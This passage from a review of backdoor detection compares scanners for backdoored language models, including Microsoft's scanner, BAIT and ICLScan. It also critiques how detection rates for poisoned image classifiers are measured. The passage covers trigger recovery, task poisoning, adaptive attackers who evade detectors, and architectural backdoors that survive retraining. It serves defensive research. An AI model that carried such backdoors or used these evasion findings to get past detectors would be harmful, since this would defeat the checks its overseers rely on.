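The table compares the scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-response backdoors. BAIT searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of that response, on the assumption that a backdoored model given the correct first token will continue with the rest. ICLScan tests whether the model is unusually easy to backdoor with examples in the prompt, and must be given the behaviour to test for.

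| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These differences are based on 6 or 12 models per row. BAIT's percentages match fractions of 7 and 13 models, so its results apparently include one extra model in each group.

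Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's target behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but the last one used a different test for each kind of backdoor. One measured how alike the triggered responses were, and the other counted security flaws in code. A backdoor that subtly changed the model's political opinions would need its own test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, and recommends it as one component of a wider defence.

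### Triggers that are not strings

The scanner also relies on the model reproducing its trigger, which is less likely if the trigger is a topic or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This experiment tested only the premise of the first step of Microsoft's scanner, and it used a single sampling setting.

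Qin, Hua and colleagues used a model's internal activations to search for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They started from the backdoored behaviour, which the defender must already know, and looked for a direction in the activations that produces it. These methods recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

Hughes and colleagues also assume that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Their simplest method adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce that behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that optimised a string step by step never found the trigger, and instead tended to find strings that make the model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

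The ranking test was easier than a real search because Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger on the list. Trying every pair from 24,000 tokens would take 576 million tests, so the method can't easily extend to longer phrases. A first-place rank can also mean little, because in one model trained to judge whether requests were safe, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe".

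For triggers defined by their meaning, the method could identify only a broad category. A model that learned to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. These extra responses make the backdoor easier to find by accident but harder to describe exactly.

Poisoning that targets a whole task has no trigger to recover, so Sun and colleagues compare the suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from. They measure how much the two models' next-token predictions differ on each of 141 tasks and select the three tasks with the largest differences. They then generate responses from both models and look for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the suspect model's responses but in none of the original's.

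The main test used 108 models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean samples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. It flagged one of 30 clean models. But the result depended on how many tasks the clean training data covered. In a test on 12 poisoned models, the method identified the poisoned task in eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but in at most two when it covered 40 or 100, because ordinary fine-tuning had changed other tasks more than the poisoned one.

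Sun and colleagues also tried using the models' hidden activations and attention to find the poisoned task. Neither worked better than comparing the models' predictions, which requires no access to their internals.

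## How far can published detection rates be trusted?

The success of Sun and colleagues' method for language models depended on how many tasks the clean training data covered. Published results for image classifiers also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

### What researchers test

Abad and colleagues reviewed how researchers tested the defences in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025. Over 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In their conclusion, they write that 73% used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers used three datasets.

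About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (55% of those at AI conferences and 67% of those at security conferences), although the review's introduction says that researchers almost never test defences this way. The 58% includes mild tests, such as FLARE's test with 5,000 poisoned images. Clean-label attacks are rare in these papers, though the review gives no figure. The two most common attacks date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021.

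Poisoning rates are also often high. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) poisons 10% of the training data for most of its attacks, over 30 times the rate used in Qi and colleagues' main tests.

### Tests with default settings

Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments, using five attacks, four types of network and three datasets. They give the number of defences as 15 in some places and 16 in others. Their table lists 16 defences in 15 rows, because I-BAU and BAN share a row.

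The table below shows results for five of these defences, averaged over networks and attacks, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Without any attack or defence, the networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | ImageNet-1K accuracy | ImageNet-1K attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
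| SCALE-UP | 63.2% | 62.4% | 19.6% | 84.7% |
| NAD (retrains the network to erase triggers) | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU (makes the network unlearn triggers) | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Trap and Replace (confines the backdoor to a replaceable part) | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |

The defence NAD worked well on MNIST, with accuracy of 92 to 99% and attack success of about 10 to 18%, but on ImageNet-1K its accuracy was no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. PDB also did well on MNIST. On CIFAR-100 it kept 64.8% accuracy but let 36.7% of attacks through, and on ImageNet-1K it failed to finish.

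*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which selects a subset of the training data that appears to be clean, showed the opposite pattern. In the same experiments, it had 12.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 but 70.8% on ImageNet-1K, where it cut attack success to 0.2%. The difficulty of the dataset therefore doesn't explain all the failures.

Attack success rates mean little if the network no longer classifies images correctly. A network that puts every image in the same class has an attack success rate of 100% if that class is the target and 0% otherwise. On ImageNet-1K, the Anti-Backdoor Learning defence had an attack success rate of 0.0% but an accuracy of only 0.1%. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported accuracy on clean images.

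Abad and colleagues ran each defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably understated how well several of them can work. Some runs may also have failed for unrelated reasons. With no poison in ImageNet-1K, Spectral Signatures had an accuracy of 0.1%, compared with 14 to 16% with poison. Removing part of each class shouldn't have that effect. The results are better evidence of what a defender might get from downloaded code than of what each method can achieve. They also don't show how well the defences work against adaptive attacks, because none of the five attacks was designed against the defence it faced.

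Results also vary by chance, so a single run can be misleading. When the team repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

### Information a defender would not have

Researchers know which samples they poisoned, and this knowledge can influence a test in several ways. For example, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE need an estimate of the number of poisoned samples, and researchers often supply the true number in experiments.

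In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) measured how much knowing the target class helps detection. Their attack changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's labels but none of its images, and the network learns to classify dogs as cats when a faint wave pattern is present. When SPECTRE removed the same share of every class, it found 84.9% of the wrong labels only after deleting half the dataset, including about 23,700 clean images. Given the target class, it found 82.8% while deleting 1,739 clean images. The full version of SPECTRE tries to identify the target class itself, so its results would depend on whether it chose correctly.

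The same study shows the advantage of a well-chosen threshold. Its preferred detector uses DINOv2, a public image network trained without the dataset's labels, to check whether each image resembles the average image of its labelled class. In the dog attack, this detector could find 90% of the wrong labels while deleting 2,082 clean images, but choosing the threshold for that result required knowing which labels were wrong. With a threshold that a defender could set, it found 67.7%. In another attack, which made the network classify trucks as deer, it found 91.3% with the defender's threshold.

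A fixed threshold can also work on one dataset and fail on another. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, used a version of Activation Clustering that flags a class's smaller cluster if it holds at most 35% of the class. On chest X-rays with 10% of the data poisoned, poison made up 28% of the target class, and the method found at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images in every run. On CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rate, poison made up half of the target class, and the method found none of the 5,000 poisoned images, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. The two clusters were probably too similar in size for either to be flagged.

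Spectral scores also failed in that CIFAR-10 test, with an AUROC of 0.545. Tamang does not explain why, but the scoring formula suggests a reason. When a class is half poison, its average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups. Both groups are then equally far from the average, so their scores are similar.

A defender may not know whether high or low scores are suspicious. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested a detector called LID, which scores a sample using the distances to its nearest neighbours. Poisoned samples usually scored high at low poisoning rates, but at a 10% rate they all scored lower than the clean ones. A defender who knew the rate could reverse the ranking, but one who followed the usual rule of removing high-scoring samples would remove clean ones.

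### Is the reference set really clean?

Many detectors need a clean reference set, and researchers can guarantee that theirs is clean. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in images. It found 99.95% of poisoned samples when all 100 reference images were clean, and 3.11% when one of them was poisoned.

If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, 100 images picked at random have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image. Checking them by hand helps find wrong labels, but people did little better than chance at spotting clean-label poison.

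Other defences were less sensitive to contamination of the reference set. Zeng and colleagues tested five defences, and their table shows dramatic deterioration with less than 1% poison for only one, a method for removing backdoors. They tested the other four with between 1% and 20%, but say that all five deteriorate dramatically below 1%, a claim that *SAGE* (2026) repeats. SCAn also tolerated a good deal of contamination in its developers' tests. A published detection rate is therefore more useful if the paper also reports how it changes as contamination increases.

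### A better detection score can produce a worse network

Dey and Islam compared their detector with Confident Learning, a standard method for finding wrong labels. In the dog attack, Confident Learning had the higher AUROC, 0.959 compared with 0.951. But when each method removed the same number of images before retraining, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% of the time with their detector.

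AUROC measures the whole ranking, but the defender removes only the top-ranked samples, and Confident Learning placed more clean images among them. A detection score alone can hide this problem, which a test that includes retraining would reveal.

### Why results on clean data matter

A defender usually doesn't know whether anyone has attacked the data. If one dataset in 100 contains a backdoor, a defender who screens all 100 gains protection from only one screening, and anything flagged in the other 99 datasets is a false positive. Elimination and attack success rates don't measure these false positives.

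Tamang trained five networks on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, and ran Activation Clustering on each. The method flagged nothing in three of them, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images. A defender who trained only one network could therefore get a false warning by chance, and training several would help to reveal it.

Some defences also reduce the accuracy of networks that have no backdoor. In Abad and colleagues' tests on clean CIFAR-100, accuracy was 69.1% with Spectral Signatures, 55.3% with Trap and Replace and 39.6% with I-BAU, compared with about 80% for undefended networks. Most papers in their review don't discuss what happens when there is no attack.

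### False alarms when triggers are rare

Suppose 100 of a million inputs to a deployed network carry a trigger, and a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%.

```
real alarms  = 0.99 × 100     =     99
false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 =  9,999
all alarms                    = 10,098
share real   = 99 / 10,098    ≈     1%
```

In a laboratory test with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean inputs, the same detector would raise 990 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. Precision and F1 scores from such balanced tests therefore don't apply to a system where triggers are rare.

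For half of the alarms to be real in the first example, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Showing that a detector's rate is below that, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about 30,000 clean inputs without a false alarm. Gao et al. and Ma et al. used 2,000. A detector that raises no false alarms on 2,000 clean inputs could still have a true rate as high as 0.15% at the same confidence level, or about 1,500 false alarms per million inputs.

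Measured false positive rates are often much higher. The detector in *Probe before You Talk* (2025) screens prompts to language models, with its threshold set to flag 5% of a sample of harmless prompts. On new prompts, it caught 99 to 100% of the triggered ones and flagged 5 to 8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, a million prompts with 100 triggered ones among them would produce about 50,000 to 80,000 false alarms. *RPP* (2026), which presents a rival detector, measured false positive rates of 8.5 to 32.3% for SCALE-UP across ten attacks.

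Screening CIFAR-10's training data with a 1% false positive rate removes about 500 clean images. This happens once and usually matters little unless those images include most of a rare group. At inference time, each false alarm affects a particular decision and takes time to check. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 168 hours to check the 10,098 alarms in the example.

A second detector could check the inputs the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. The mistakes probably wouldn't be fully independent, because an unusual clean image could set off both detectors.

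### Can a beatable detector still be useful?

Defenders can argue that a detector that misses some attackers may still be worth using if it makes attacks take more effort or work less reliably, as long as its own drawbacks are acceptable. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks partly support this argument, since hiding the poison often made the backdoor less effective.

Dey and Islam provide more direct evidence. One of their detectors checks whether an image's label matches those of its nearest neighbours. In the truck attack, an attacker who ignored this detector succeeded 99.9% of the time. When the attacker could change a label only if at least 10% of the image's neighbours already had the new one, success fell to 1.7%. Evasion was easier in the dog attack, where attackers who knew which detector they faced still succeeded 14 to 24% of the time after the defence, compared with 6.1% for a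 network trained on correct labels. These attackers only chose which labels to change, so a more capable attacker who redesigned the rest of the attack might do better.

A detector that forces an attacker to poison more samples could also make the attack much more expensive. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset costs about $10, while poisoning 0.1% costs about $10,000. On those figures, having to poison ten times as many samples would raise the cost a thousandfold. The detector would achieve little, however, if the attacker could avoid it by choosing a different trigger.

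To support the claim that a detector makes attacks harder, researchers would need to find the easiest attack that works with and without it. They could measure how many poisoned samples an attacker needs to reach 90% attack success after the defender has filtered the data and retrained. The attacker should know the detector and be free to redesign the whole attack, while the defender should set the detection threshold without knowing the trigger, target class or poisoning rate. If the detector raises the number of samples needed from 150 to 1,500 under these conditions, it has made the attack harder. The time spent inventing an evasion matters less, because later attackers can reuse the code once someone publishes it.

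The comparison should also include other routes of attack. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes backdoors that attackers build into a network's structure, for instance as an extra branch that responds to a trigger. In one experiment it cites, such a backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean ImageNet data. The same treatment cut the success rate of a *BadNets* backdoor to below 2%. A defender who screens training data but downloads network designs from untrusted sources may only push attackers towards architectural backdoors.
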